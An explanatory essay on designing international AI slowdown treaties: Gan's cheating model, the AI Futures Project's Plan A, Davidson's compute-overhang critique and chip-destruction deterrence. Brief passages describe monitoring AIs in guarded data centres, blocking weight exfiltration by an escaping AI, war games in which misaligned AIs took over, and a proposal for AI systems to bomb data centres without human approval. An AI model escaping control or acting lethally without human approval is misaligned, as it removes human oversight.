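Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the case of secret cheating. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower makes progress through its own research, at a speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G* every month. If the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower catches up after

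T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

This takes longer than the six-month lead suggests, because the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer. In Gan's example about 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader at first, and catching up takes 12 months. (The formula assumes that the follower's own research keeps a constant speed. Gan's full model lets it accelerate.)

If both countries raced, the chance of a worldwide AI catastrophe would be 80 per cent. It would be 29 per cent if the leader alone stopped for those 12 months and spent them on safety research, 27 per cent if both paused for a year, and 7 per cent if both paused for two years. These figures apply only if the danger ends once one country finishes developing very advanced AI. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, a pause by the leader alone would lower the risk only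 from 99 to 94 per cent.

In the same model, two rules that the AI Futures Project proposed for American companies raise the worldwide chance of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk raises it from 80 to 97 per cent, and a rule that researchers may use only older models raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is already powerful, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. A fixed cap that leaves 5 per cent of compute for research on stronger models and 25 per cent for safety research lowers the chance to 41 per cent.

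When both countries pause, the response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The gap between the countries stays the same during the pause, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles only every year, because each extra chip helps research less. A follower that starts cheating after two years is as far behind as it was at the start, but it can do research four times as fast. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though both countries have kept the rules until then.

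### When the pause stops being worth keeping

Gan then asks whether the two governments would still want the agreement. Each receives 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only 1.0 because both are racing again.

More monitoring makes cheating less attractive. If inspectors would find a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month and the response window is *w* months, the chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Compared with a race, a successful cheater gains 2.2 and cooperation gains 1.5, so cheating has no advantage over cooperating when *m* × *w* is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

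Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the price at 27 points per unit of *m*, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 points it gains from cooperating. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The agreement therefore needs a response window of at least 6.89 months, which is 0.383 divided by this maximum. In the example, the window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months.

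| Case | Last month in which both could still want the pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

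Equal safety research makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides, which makes cheating less tempting. The calculation ends at 31.8 months because the pause in the example lasts three years, and after that point a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

A state that left openly would give the other states more time than one that cheated. With Finke's four months' notice, those states would have nearly ten months at the two-year point instead of less than six.

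### What the dates depend on

The points are invented, and Gan says no evidence guides the values behind them. The months in the table therefore show how the agreement reacts to changes, but they don't predict when a real agreement would fail. The conclusion that the window shrinks is much more robust, because it requires only that the follower's research capacity keeps growing while the gap stays the same.

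Gan also uses "deterrence" in a weak sense. At the cheapest level of monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, a cheater would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Governments that feared a catastrophe would want cheating to succeed much less often. That would take more monitoring, which they might refuse to pay for.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. If only the final result mattered, cheating would gain the follower little. The assumption makes more sense if, for instance, a country could use a temporary lead to launch a disabling cyberattack.

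Finally, the agreement depends on the leader being willing to restart if it discovers cheating, as it would be in the main example. But if governments believed the much higher risks in Gan's own simulation, the leader would rather wait than join a race that would probably end in disaster. Its threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement could then work only until month 10.4. By this reasoning, a very frightening technology makes a pause more valuable but the threat to punish cheating less credible.

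### Freezing the chips too

The response window shrinks because chips accumulate, so a halt that also froze the stock of chips should stop it from shrinking. Gan does not calculate this case, but a rough estimate from the published equations is that, with no growth in compute, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it started cheating in the first month or the twentieth. This is far above the 6.89 months the agreement needs. It is also longer than the 12 months in the main example, because there the follower's chips multiply while it is catching up.

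The freeze would help nearly equal countries less. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only about five months by the same method, so even with the freeze, an agreement on the terms of Gan's example would not work between them without cheaper monitoring.

The draft treaty allows something close to a freeze on the stock of AI chips. Its council may cap yearly chip production to stop members from stockpiling for a breakout, while leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. The ban on research into better chips would keep the replacements from being much faster. But the cap is optional, and both powers would have to agree to it. Finke's proposal has no such cap. Governments can decide deliberately whether the stock should grow during a slowdown, as they do in Plan A, a proposal for a slowdown by the United States and China.

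A freeze has drawbacks that Gan's model leaves out. In the model, more chips don't speed up safety research, so a freeze doesn't slow it. In practice, safety researchers need compute, and so do the customers whose payments make a long halt easier to bear. Hidden chips would also matter more, because the secret stock would grow while the legal stock didn't.

A ban on new chips would go further than a freeze. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so the total number of chips would fall and a breakout would become slower over time. Unlike most restrictions, this one would leave less overhang the longer it lasted. But chip factories would lose their skilled workers, as Britain's armour makers did in the 1920s, and governments would struggle to rebuild the industry if they later decided that AI was safe.

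### Drafts kept for a crisis

Even if no government adopts the draft, its text could save time later. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may agree on serious international rules only after an AI disaster, when the consequences of doing nothing have become too severe. They recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" treaties, made of separate parts, that governments could adopt quickly. They also want the texts to state in advance which AI risks are unacceptable.

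The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. The test-ban drafts of 1962 are perhaps a closer parallel. They made the 1963 treaty quicker to write but did not cause it.

Wilkinson and colleagues find that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. This favours the first two stages of the draft treaty, which would create contacts and records that officials could use at once. Without these, the treaty would require governments to register chips that nobody had begun to count.

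A treaty drafted in advance can also be wrong for the crisis that occurs. After a failure in the financial system, governments would have little need for a worldwide ban on large training runs, but an organisation with a full draft would be tempted to offer it anyway. The two versions of the draft treaty help a little, because negotiators could compare a council of two with a council of 15 instead of starting from nothing.

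Drafts also go out of date. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run at their limit would produce a much more capable model in December 2026 than when they chose the limit. They kept the numbers in the main text to make the proposal concrete, but they say a real treaty might leave such details to be settled separately, as governments did with inspections under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

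## Plan A: a verified US–China slowdown

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project doubts that rivals would keep any agreement that long. Its own proposal, Plan A, lets AI advance slowly under joint inspection and tries to get through the dangerous part in about ten years. *AI 2040*, which the project published in July 2026, presents the plan as a year-by-year story. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast, so American leaders make good decisions throughout, while other governments pursue their own interests. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the story, but the project thinks it would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

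Larsen, one of the authors, described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The authors put the chance that governments do anything like this at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

### How the deal would work

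In the scenario, the United States and China strike their deal in 2029, when AI is about to take over AI research. Development stops for about six months while inspectors set up their checks. As in Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors track new chips from the factory and use sales records to find existing ones. Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of the existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario. Both countries then gather these chips in declared data centres, where each audits the other.

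Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the two governments could start the slowdown without new technology. Inspectors would visit every data centre and check by hand that the chips were cold. The chips would earn nothing while they were off, and a crash programme to build monitored data centres would take six to 18 months. Governments could avoid most of this cost by developing the monitoring devices beforehand.

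Under the deal, each government regulates its own companies, with no world regulator, and the two governments raise a ceiling on how capable AI may be in step with each other. Companies publish their training code and methods and a running log of what their research data centres are doing, so rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists can look for violations. Companies keep customers' conversations private and guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other countries join over time to form a group called the Consortium, whose members decide which new algorithms are too dangerous to use.

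Publishing research also helps cheats. One author estimates that a covert project could use about 38 per cent of the legal projects' progress under full publication, but only 7 per cent if auditors worked in sealed isolation. Publication would give the public about 90 per cent of the information that matters for judging whether the models were safe, while sealed auditing would give it almost none. Plan A calls for publication despite the leaks because it allows this scrutiny.

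The deal slows software progress but lets the stock of compute grow enormously. One argument for this is that governments can count and guard chips, whereas ideas leak. Another is that extra compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Many current models reason in readable text, known as a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. Models that reason in their own internal code, nicknamed neuralese, may be more efficient but are much harder to check. A developer with ten times as many chips can keep the readable method even if it needs ten times as much compute. Kokotajlo also suspects that larger versions of familiar designs carry less risk than new designs.

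In the story, the two countries stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, once it is about as capable as the best human experts. The countries don't need to trust these systems completely, because they keep them in guarded data centres where people and other AIs monitor them. Billions of copies then work on alignment for several years. They succeed by about 2040, and humans hand AI control of matters such as nuclear weapons, then allow superintelligence. If the research fails, the pause can continue.

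Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should limit its own companies first and then ask China to match it, because China would take the offer more seriously. He also put even odds on AI fully automating its own research by the end of 2028, before the deal in the story begins, so a slowdown that waits for China's agreement might start too late.

### How likely the authors think failure is

One author estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years. Another estimates a chance of about 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the other parties to the deal, or comes close enough to force them to abandon it.

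The 50 per cent figure rests on the base rate of failure among earlier agreements and on judgment about how closely an AI deal would resemble them. Alexander's examples are the treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the Iran deal, which by his count barely lasted two years. In a list of open questions from the day after its *Plan A* scenario appeared, the AI Futures Project calls for a more serious study of these base rates. An AI deal would be a much bigger undertaking than any of its precedents, which could make it harder to keep or harder to abandon.

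The estimate also groups very different outcomes together. The Open Skies Treaty degraded in 2020, but its remaining members still fly observation missions. The Iran deal degraded in 2019, but inspectors could estimate Iran's uranium stock until June 2025. One country leaving Plan A while the others kept publishing their logs would count as degradation, and so would a full race to superintelligence.

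The timing of a breakdown matters a good deal. If the risk is the same every year, a 50 per cent risk over ten years is about 7 per cent a year. The deal would then have about a 19 per cent chance of failing in its first three years and a 31 per cent chance of failing in the next seven, so more than half of the risk would fall in the years when the stock of compute is largest.

The scenario includes a covert project in which the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric dam, and calculates how much electricity the site would need and how fast its research could go. The median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. Alexander reports that even with 1.5 per cent, a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The scenario gives the dam project less than a 10 per cent chance of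 success, since it would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough. The broader 20 per cent also covers other projects and cases in which a near-success forces the legal projects to speed up.

Kokotajlo also argues more generally that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's largest companies to get there in a few months, so the fear of covert projects is also a reason to want a deal. That is a fair argument for signing, but it doesn't show that the deal would be safe from cheating, because the large companies would be holding back under it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site objected that China might sign and cheat even if its chance of winning were small, because the deal would slow America down in any case.

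The person who made the 20 per cent estimate considers a successful covert project about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown. Breakdown is still the larger danger on these numbers, and he thinks people underrate it. Kokotajlo worries most that the deal will hold but regulators will approve a dangerous AI system. He expects this to be most likely in the early years, when regulators have the least experience. Even if governments adopted Plan A, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

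The group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Around ten began with the United States and China already committed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the players restricted compute without making research public. They learned little about alignment in several years because few people could work with the models. Then a new American administration lifted the limits, companies rushed ahead, and misaligned AIs took over. Ten games among invited players can't tell us how likely these outcomes are, but they do show how a slowdown can last for years and produce almost nothing useful, which the transparency rules are meant to prevent.

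### What a collapse would release

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the scenario's own figures, in which the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then multiplies by about 1.3 to 2 each year until 2040. Three years of fivefold growth multiply the stock by 125, which Davidson rounds to 100. A fourth year of fivefold growth and six slower years multiply it by roughly 100 again.

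Davidson uses the authors' estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Compute increases tenfold twice by 2033, which makes the explosion 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and four times by 2040, which makes it about 600 times as fast. If an explosion in 2030 would have taken a year, one in 2033 would take about two weeks and one in 2040 less than a day.

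The AI Futures Project is unsure about the fivefold figure. In its list of open questions, it estimates that cutting compute tenfold would slow an explosion about sixfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 3.5 and 8. The next table applies both ends of that range, and Davidson's figure, to the scenario's growth rates without rounding intermediate results.

| Start of year | Compute compared with 2030 | Length if each tenfold gives 3.5× speed | Length at 5× | Length at 8× |
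|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 times | 152 days | 118 days | 85 days |
| 2032 | 25 times | 63 days | 38 days | 20 days |
| 2033 | 125 times | 26 days | 12 days | 5 days |
| 2034 | 630 times | 11 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| 2037 | 2,500 times | 5 days | 37 hours | 7 hours |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 58 hours | 14 hours | 2 hours |

The bottom rows are hard to believe. Some experiments take days however many chips a developer has, and researchers, even artificial ones, have to wait for a result before they plan the next test. The range also comes from asking what a tenfold cut would do, so using it for a 10,000-fold increase stretches it a long way. But the basic point survives these doubts. Even with the most favourable figure, a year has shrunk to less than a month by the start of 2033. (Kokotajlo's own rough example is one year in 2029 and one month in 2033.)

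Besides chips, the overhang would include algorithms that companies had published and the Consortium had banned, which a country that left the deal could use almost at once. By then more companies and countries would own enough chips to attempt an explosion, so each would have more rivals to fear. Davidson thinks this could make the pause unstable, since a government that expected someone else to cheat would be tempted to cheat first.

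After an arms-control treaty ends, rivals who catch up normally reach the arsenals they would have built anyway. If Plan A collapses, it can leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal. Without the deal, the intelligence explosion would have happened in about 2030. If the deal collapses in 2034, the explosion happens four years later, with 630 times as much compute as it would have had in 2030. The world would have had four more years of alignment research, but much less time to react once the explosion began.

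How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, a faster one could hardly be much worse. But if the risk of extinction were only 10 per cent, and compute shortages would have prevented any explosion, Plan A's extra chips could make one possible. People who disagree about how bad it would be for Plan A to fail may therefore agree on the arithmetic and disagree only about the risk without a deal.

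### Destroying the chips on purpose

Davidson raised this problem with the authors before they published. Their remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal began, leaving both with roughly the chips they had before.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo described two ways to enforce the slowdown, both similar to measures that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft. The first is to design new chips that stop working without a regular coded signal from the rival country. The second is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and for China to build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its sites. If Chinese troops advanced on the American ones, the staff would wreck the chips to keep China from capturing them.

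Plan A uses these locations to lower the risk of war. A Chinese missile strike on data centres near Washington could easily start a world war, while the loss of an empty building in Mongolia might not. Data centres far from the rival would also be harder to destroy, and their owner might try to hold on to them.

Each country would keep a reserve, called cold storage, that the other side could not reach. The reserves would match the balance of compute before the deal, which Davidson puts at 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. One proposal is to add things to the reserve that both sides would want to survive, such as chips that can run only one safe model.

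The remedy works only if both governments notice a breach, are willing to destroy the chips, and do so quickly. Davidson doubts all three, especially that they would be willing.

### Noticing in time

At the fivefold figure, the other governments would have about 12 days to detect and stop an explosion that began in early 2033, and a day and a half if it began in 2037. In Gan's model they had several months to respond, and even the Iran deal's snapback procedure could take 65 days.

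Kokotajlo's answer is the public log, which is probably the fastest way anyone has proposed to detect violations. If government auditors came once a month, a company could break the rules for weeks between visits. The auditors might also mistake a dangerous project for harmless research. A log that anyone can read as it updates has many more reviewers, including rival companies with a strong incentive to report cheating.

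But it works only while the log is accurate. Davidson expects a government that planned to cheat to attack the monitoring system first, perhaps with millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses. He suggests that all countries train their AIs to refuse such work, though he admits that people strengthening the system also need to study its weaknesses. A cheating government could also copy its weights and new methods to a safe place before its rival reacted, and it would then lead the race to rebuild. To prevent theft, the plan makes the connections to data centres so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. This is a good precaution against an AI trying to escape, but a weaker one against the government that runs the building.

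Even when a log shows what a data centre is doing, it may not be clear whether that is a breach. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, led to an exchange with Kokotajlo in which its author compared nuclear deterrence with deterrence in AI. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other can see it. An intelligence explosion might look at first like an unusually productive research project, and governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree.

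### Destroying quickly enough

Davidson's essay for Forethought describes how a country planning to cheat could secretly disable the switches in its chips, disrupt its rival's armed forces, and fly in troops to defend its data centres for the few days it needed. He suggests banning each country's military from the region around its own data centres. Kokotajlo recommends using both the switches and the foreign sites, partly because politicians who distrust one method may trust the other.

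A third strong power complicates the plan. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres near the United States and others near China. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also cheat together.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to making the data centres vulnerable at all. A nuclear power can wait during a false alarm because its submarines would survive an attack, but data centres in Mongolia would not, so in a crisis each government would be tempted to act first. Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than countries with their own wishes. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could host the data centres instead, and that some would welcome the influence that hosting brings.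 But a host could seize or switch off the chips for its own reasons, which adds another way for the deal to fail.

### Being willing to do it

In nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. Davidson points out that the same logic protects a country that cheats under Plan A. If the United States broke the deal, China might decide not to attack American data centres for fear of losing its own.

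The damage from carrying out the threat would also keep growing. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s, and only 8 per cent of Americans are still in paid work by 2036–37. Destroying data centres alone would not be enough, because robots and chip factories could quickly replace them. Each country would therefore also have to put its factories and robots where the other could destroy them, and carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia's lobbying persuaded Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying them.

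Kokotajlo says that destroying the chips is meant to involve a large loss. If governments could destroy them without losing much, they would do so in quarrels over tariffs. He wants them to do it only when they fear something even more, such as a rival about to gain complete power over them. They would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. On this view, a government that chose not to destroy the chips would have judged that the danger was not so great.

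When pressed, Kokotajlo described how the deal could go wrong. A new president who favours AI takes office after several quiet years. American companies say they have found a safe way to build superintelligence, and other governments are uneasy but not frightened enough to wreck their economies. The United States goes ahead, and everyone else hopes for the best. He still thinks this is better than no deal, because people would have had years to study the problem and criticise the safety claims.

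This reply is reasonable for a government that understands the danger. But Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that officials will misjudge the danger, and the threat of destruction depends on the same judgment. The threat would probably stop an open attempt to seize world power but do much less against a mistake made in good faith. Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that a world where the deal had collapsed would be "at least not worse" than one without it, assuming that governments would probably destroy the chips. If they didn't, the table above would apply.

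The Europeans faced a milder version of this choice with Iran. Snapback could restore either all the sanctions or none, so they waited more than five years to use it. The coded signals might allow graduated penalties, such as switching off a tenth of a country's chips for a month. A partial shutdown would be easier for a government to threaten and carry out, but it would not stop a determined cheat.

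Davidson proposes a more drastic fix. As the overhang grew, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval whenever they detected a breach. This would prevent hesitation and make the deal fully fail-deadly. But a false alarm would destroy much of the world economy, and the arrangement's safety would depend on AI systems that people had not yet learned to trust with anything comparable.

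### What happens before destruction

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how to make research visible and destroy chips, but has no procedure for deciding what companies may do. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a joint ban.

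The essay argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes was supposed to do. A government would be reluctant to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would resolve disagreements. The author suspects the gap exists because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Scher and colleagues had the same difficulty over who should approve inspections.

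Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks transparency and the threat of destruction would be a great improvement, even if countries had to improvise in each case. The critic answered that governments could use the threat for other purposes. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States, it might gain by destroying everyone's chips. China might also fear that an unstable American president would carry out the threat.

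The critic is right that written rules would help, but they would not settle everything. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A modest procedure might still be worth having, such as automatically stopping a disputed project for 60 days while experts from both countries examine it. The 1958 pause in nuclear testing left the meaning of "test" open. Plan A leaves open the harder question of what counts as dangerous research, and its penalties are much more severe.

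### Holding hardware and letting software grow

Davidson's alternative in the Forethought essay reverses the plan by having governments ban new AI chips and factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, companies could resume algorithmic research at once, but they would have to build factories and data centres before they could use much more compute, which would give the other parties time to respond.

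Davidson concedes serious drawbacks. With a fixed number of chips, developers would probably turn to smaller, more efficient models, perhaps ones that reason in neuralese, which are harder to check. Software also leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. He would respond with better security and with algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or on the type of chip the legal projects use. Hidden chips would also matter more, as they would under any hardware freeze.

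He argues for starting with software mainly because that choice is easier to reverse. Nobody yet knows whether governments could detect a breach quickly or destroy data centres reliably. If they limit chips first, they can build more later if they need them, whereas if they build first and then find that destruction won't work, they will have to dismantle enormously valuable data centres and factories, which they will be very reluctant to do.

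Kokotajlo also appeals to reversibility but reaches the opposite conclusion. He says governments can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm. He also values the extra compute for safer methods and economic growth. Still, he called Davidson's plan very reasonable and told 80,000 Hours that he would be happy with it.

The Iranian case partly supports both of them. Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges could not be undone, as Kokotajlo would expect. But Iran kept its surplus machines in storage, which suggests Davidson is right about how hard it is to make governments give up valuable equipment. The naval powers scrapped dozens of battleships in 1922, but most of them were old or unfinished, and each government could see the others doing the same.

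Neither group is sure. The AI Futures Project lists a version that limits compute among the plans it wants someone to work out in detail, and says it would be easier to enforce. In the discussion of its announcement, a contributor to the scenario preferred this route and guessed that tight chip limits could often gain 15 to 30 years without trying to stop software progress. Davidson's argument seems stronger for the first few years, because much of the response window is gone by 2034, as the table shows. If governments had tested their methods of detecting breaches and destroying chips by then, they could let the chip stock grow. They would lose some growth and some safety research while they waited, and they might have to stop software progress if new models became too hard to understand.

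### China's position after a collapse

The two designs would also leave China in different positions. The table below shows the shares of compute in Davidson's essay. The last row is an estimate for his own alternative, assuming that a ban on new chips would leave the shares roughly unchanged.

| Situation | American compute for each unit of Chinese | Knowledge of the best methods |
|---|---|---|
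| Before the deal | 10 | United States ahead |
| Plan A collapses in 2040 and the chips survive | 1.75 | Roughly equal |
| Plan A collapses in 2040 and governments destroy the chips | 10 | Roughly equal, with China close behind or level in chip technology |
| Software-first deal collapses | About 10 | Roughly equal if research is public |

Davidson worries that a collapse without destruction would leave China well placed to win the race, given its strength in manufacturing. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single world dictator. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout. It would still have the larger share, but its lead would be far smaller.

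The comparison between two countries leaves out the rest of the world, which by 2040 in the scenario has 45 per cent of all compute, against 35 per cent for the United States and 20 per cent for China. If the chips survived a collapse, the outcome could depend on which side those other countries joined, or on whether several of them started their own projects.

Destroying the chips would restore the American advantage, so the United States would have more reason than China to carry out the threat. The American lead in compute would grow from 1.75 times to ten times, which would give China a strong reason not to punish an American breach. The United States would increase its lead by punishing a Chinese breach, and might even be tempted to find one where there was none. A reserve closer to the 2040 shares would reduce both problems, but the United States would then give up its lead even if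 the deal failed.

A software-first deal would largely avoid this dispute, because there would be no new stock to destroy. But China would give up its chance to catch up in chips, and might refuse to sign. The critic of Plan A doubts that China wants a deal in any case. He puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China already leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal only if they come to fear losing control of AI or realise they won't catch up. Plan A therefore lets China's share grow partly to get China to join, but that growth also makes an American government likely to regret the deal if it ends.

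## How much failure should count when plans are ranked

Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo agree on most of the facts about Plan A, but Davidson gives more weight to the state the world would be in if the plan collapsed. How much weight that deserves depends on how likely the collapse is and on what state the world would be in if the rival plans failed.

### A formula for comparing plans

Let q be the chance that a regime collapses, S the value of the outcome if it holds, and F the value if it fails. The plan is then worth

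V = (1 − q)S + qF.

S and F need a common scale. In the examples here, both are measured as the chance of a good outcome, meaning that people get through the arrival of very powerful AI without a catastrophe. F is an average over all the ways a regime can fail. Suppose a failed regime is equally likely to have expired quietly, leaving a 0.50 chance of a good outcome, or to have ended in a secret breakout, leaving a 0.10 chance. Its F is then 0.30.

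Ranking plans by what they would achieve if everyone complied compares only their values of S, which gives the right answer only when q is zero. Ranking them only by what happens after a collapse is no better, because it assumes q is one.

Plans X and Y are invented examples. Plan X is strict and gives a 0.95 chance of a good outcome if it holds but only 0.05 if it fails, because it builds up a large overhang and none of its parts would survive a collapse. Plan Y is less strict and gives a 0.80 chance if it holds and 0.30 if it fails. With no regime, the chance is 0.20.

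| Chance of collapse | Plan X | Plan Y | No regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 37.5% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The chance of collapse at which two plans are equally good is their break-even failure probability. Let a be X's advantage over Y when both hold, and b be Y's advantage over X when both fail. The plans tie when (1 − q)a = qb, so

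q = a / (a + b).

Here a is 0.15 and b is 0.25, so the plans tie when the probability of collapse is 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. Y is better if collapse is more likely than that. The calculation uses only the gaps between the plans, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on the break-even probability if they agree on the gaps.

X is worth 0.95 − 0.90q, and having no regime is worth 0.20, so X is worse than no regime once q passes 0.83. Y is always better than no regime, because it is worth 0.30 even if it fails. A government could therefore be confident that adopting Y was better than doing nothing, even if it had no idea how long Y would last.

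The formula also shows where further work on a plan would help most. Cutting q by one percentage point adds S − F points to V, and raising F by one point adds q points. At a 50 per cent chance of collapse, plan X gains 0.9 of a point from the cut in q and 0.5 from the rise in F. Mengesha accepts that preventing failure still dominates such calculations when the stakes are existential, but asks where additional effort would do most good. For plan X, improving the fallback is the better use of effort if raising F by a point takes less than about 55 per cent as much effort as cutting q by a point. That is quite plausible, since people have worked much less on fallbacks than on prevention.

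### Ranking plans without a probability

If negotiators can't agree on a value of q, they can use minimax regret, which doesn't need one. A plan's regret in a given situation is how much worse its result is than the best result any available plan would have given. The rule is to pick the plan whose largest regret across all situations is smallest.

| Choice | Regret if regimes hold | Regret if regimes fail | Largest regret |
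|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plan Y | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| No regime | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The rule picks Y, since choosing it can cost at most 0.15.

This table assumes that anything that makes one plan fail would also make the other fail. If X could fail in circumstances where Y would have held, the largest regret for X rises to 0.75, the difference between 0.80 and 0.05. If Y could fail where X would have held, the largest regret for Y is 0.65. Y still ranks ahead of X, but by a smaller margin, and X now does no better than having no regime.

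Minimax regret ignores what people know about the chance of collapse. Even if everyone agreed that the chance was 5 per cent, making X worth 0.91 and Y 0.78, the rule would still pick Y. Another flaw is that adding a third plan can reverse its ranking of the other two, although this could not happen with X and Y because no plan can offer more than a certainty of a good outcome. The rule is therefore useful mainly as a check. If it agrees with the formula across the plausible range of q, people do not need to settle the value of q.

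### Adding time

One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of a breakdown within ten years at 50 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, that comes to about 6.7 per cent a year, or 29 per cent over five years.

The risk may instead be concentrated at particular times. Ten years contain two or three American presidential elections, and changes of president led to the US withdrawal from the Iran deal and the end of Biden's AI order. If two changes of president each had a 29 per cent chance of ending an agreement, and nothing else threatened it, the total risk would again be 50 per cent, but the designers would at least know when to expect trouble.

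F changes over time, because safety research and a better record of where the chips are raise it, while overhang lowers it. Whether F rises or falls overall can decide how long a plan should run. Suppose F starts at 0.20, the same as no regime, and rises or falls by 0.02 a year. A ten-year plan is worth 0.90 if it lasts to the end, and a five-year plan is worth 0.70. Both have a 6.7 per cent chance of collapse each year.

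| Plan | F rises by 0.02 a year | F falls by 0.02 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Five years | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The longer plan is better if F rises and worse if F falls. Its yearly risk and value on success are the same in both columns, so an analyst who looked only at those would miss the difference. If F is falling, a government could end the regime earlier or stop the fall, for example by limiting new chips.

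### How often agreements end

Nobody can know the failure rate of AI treaties, because there haven't been any. Nobody can estimate it from the test pause, the naval treaties, the Iran deal or Biden's order either, since people study these cases largely because they broke down. Larger collections of agreements are a better place to start.

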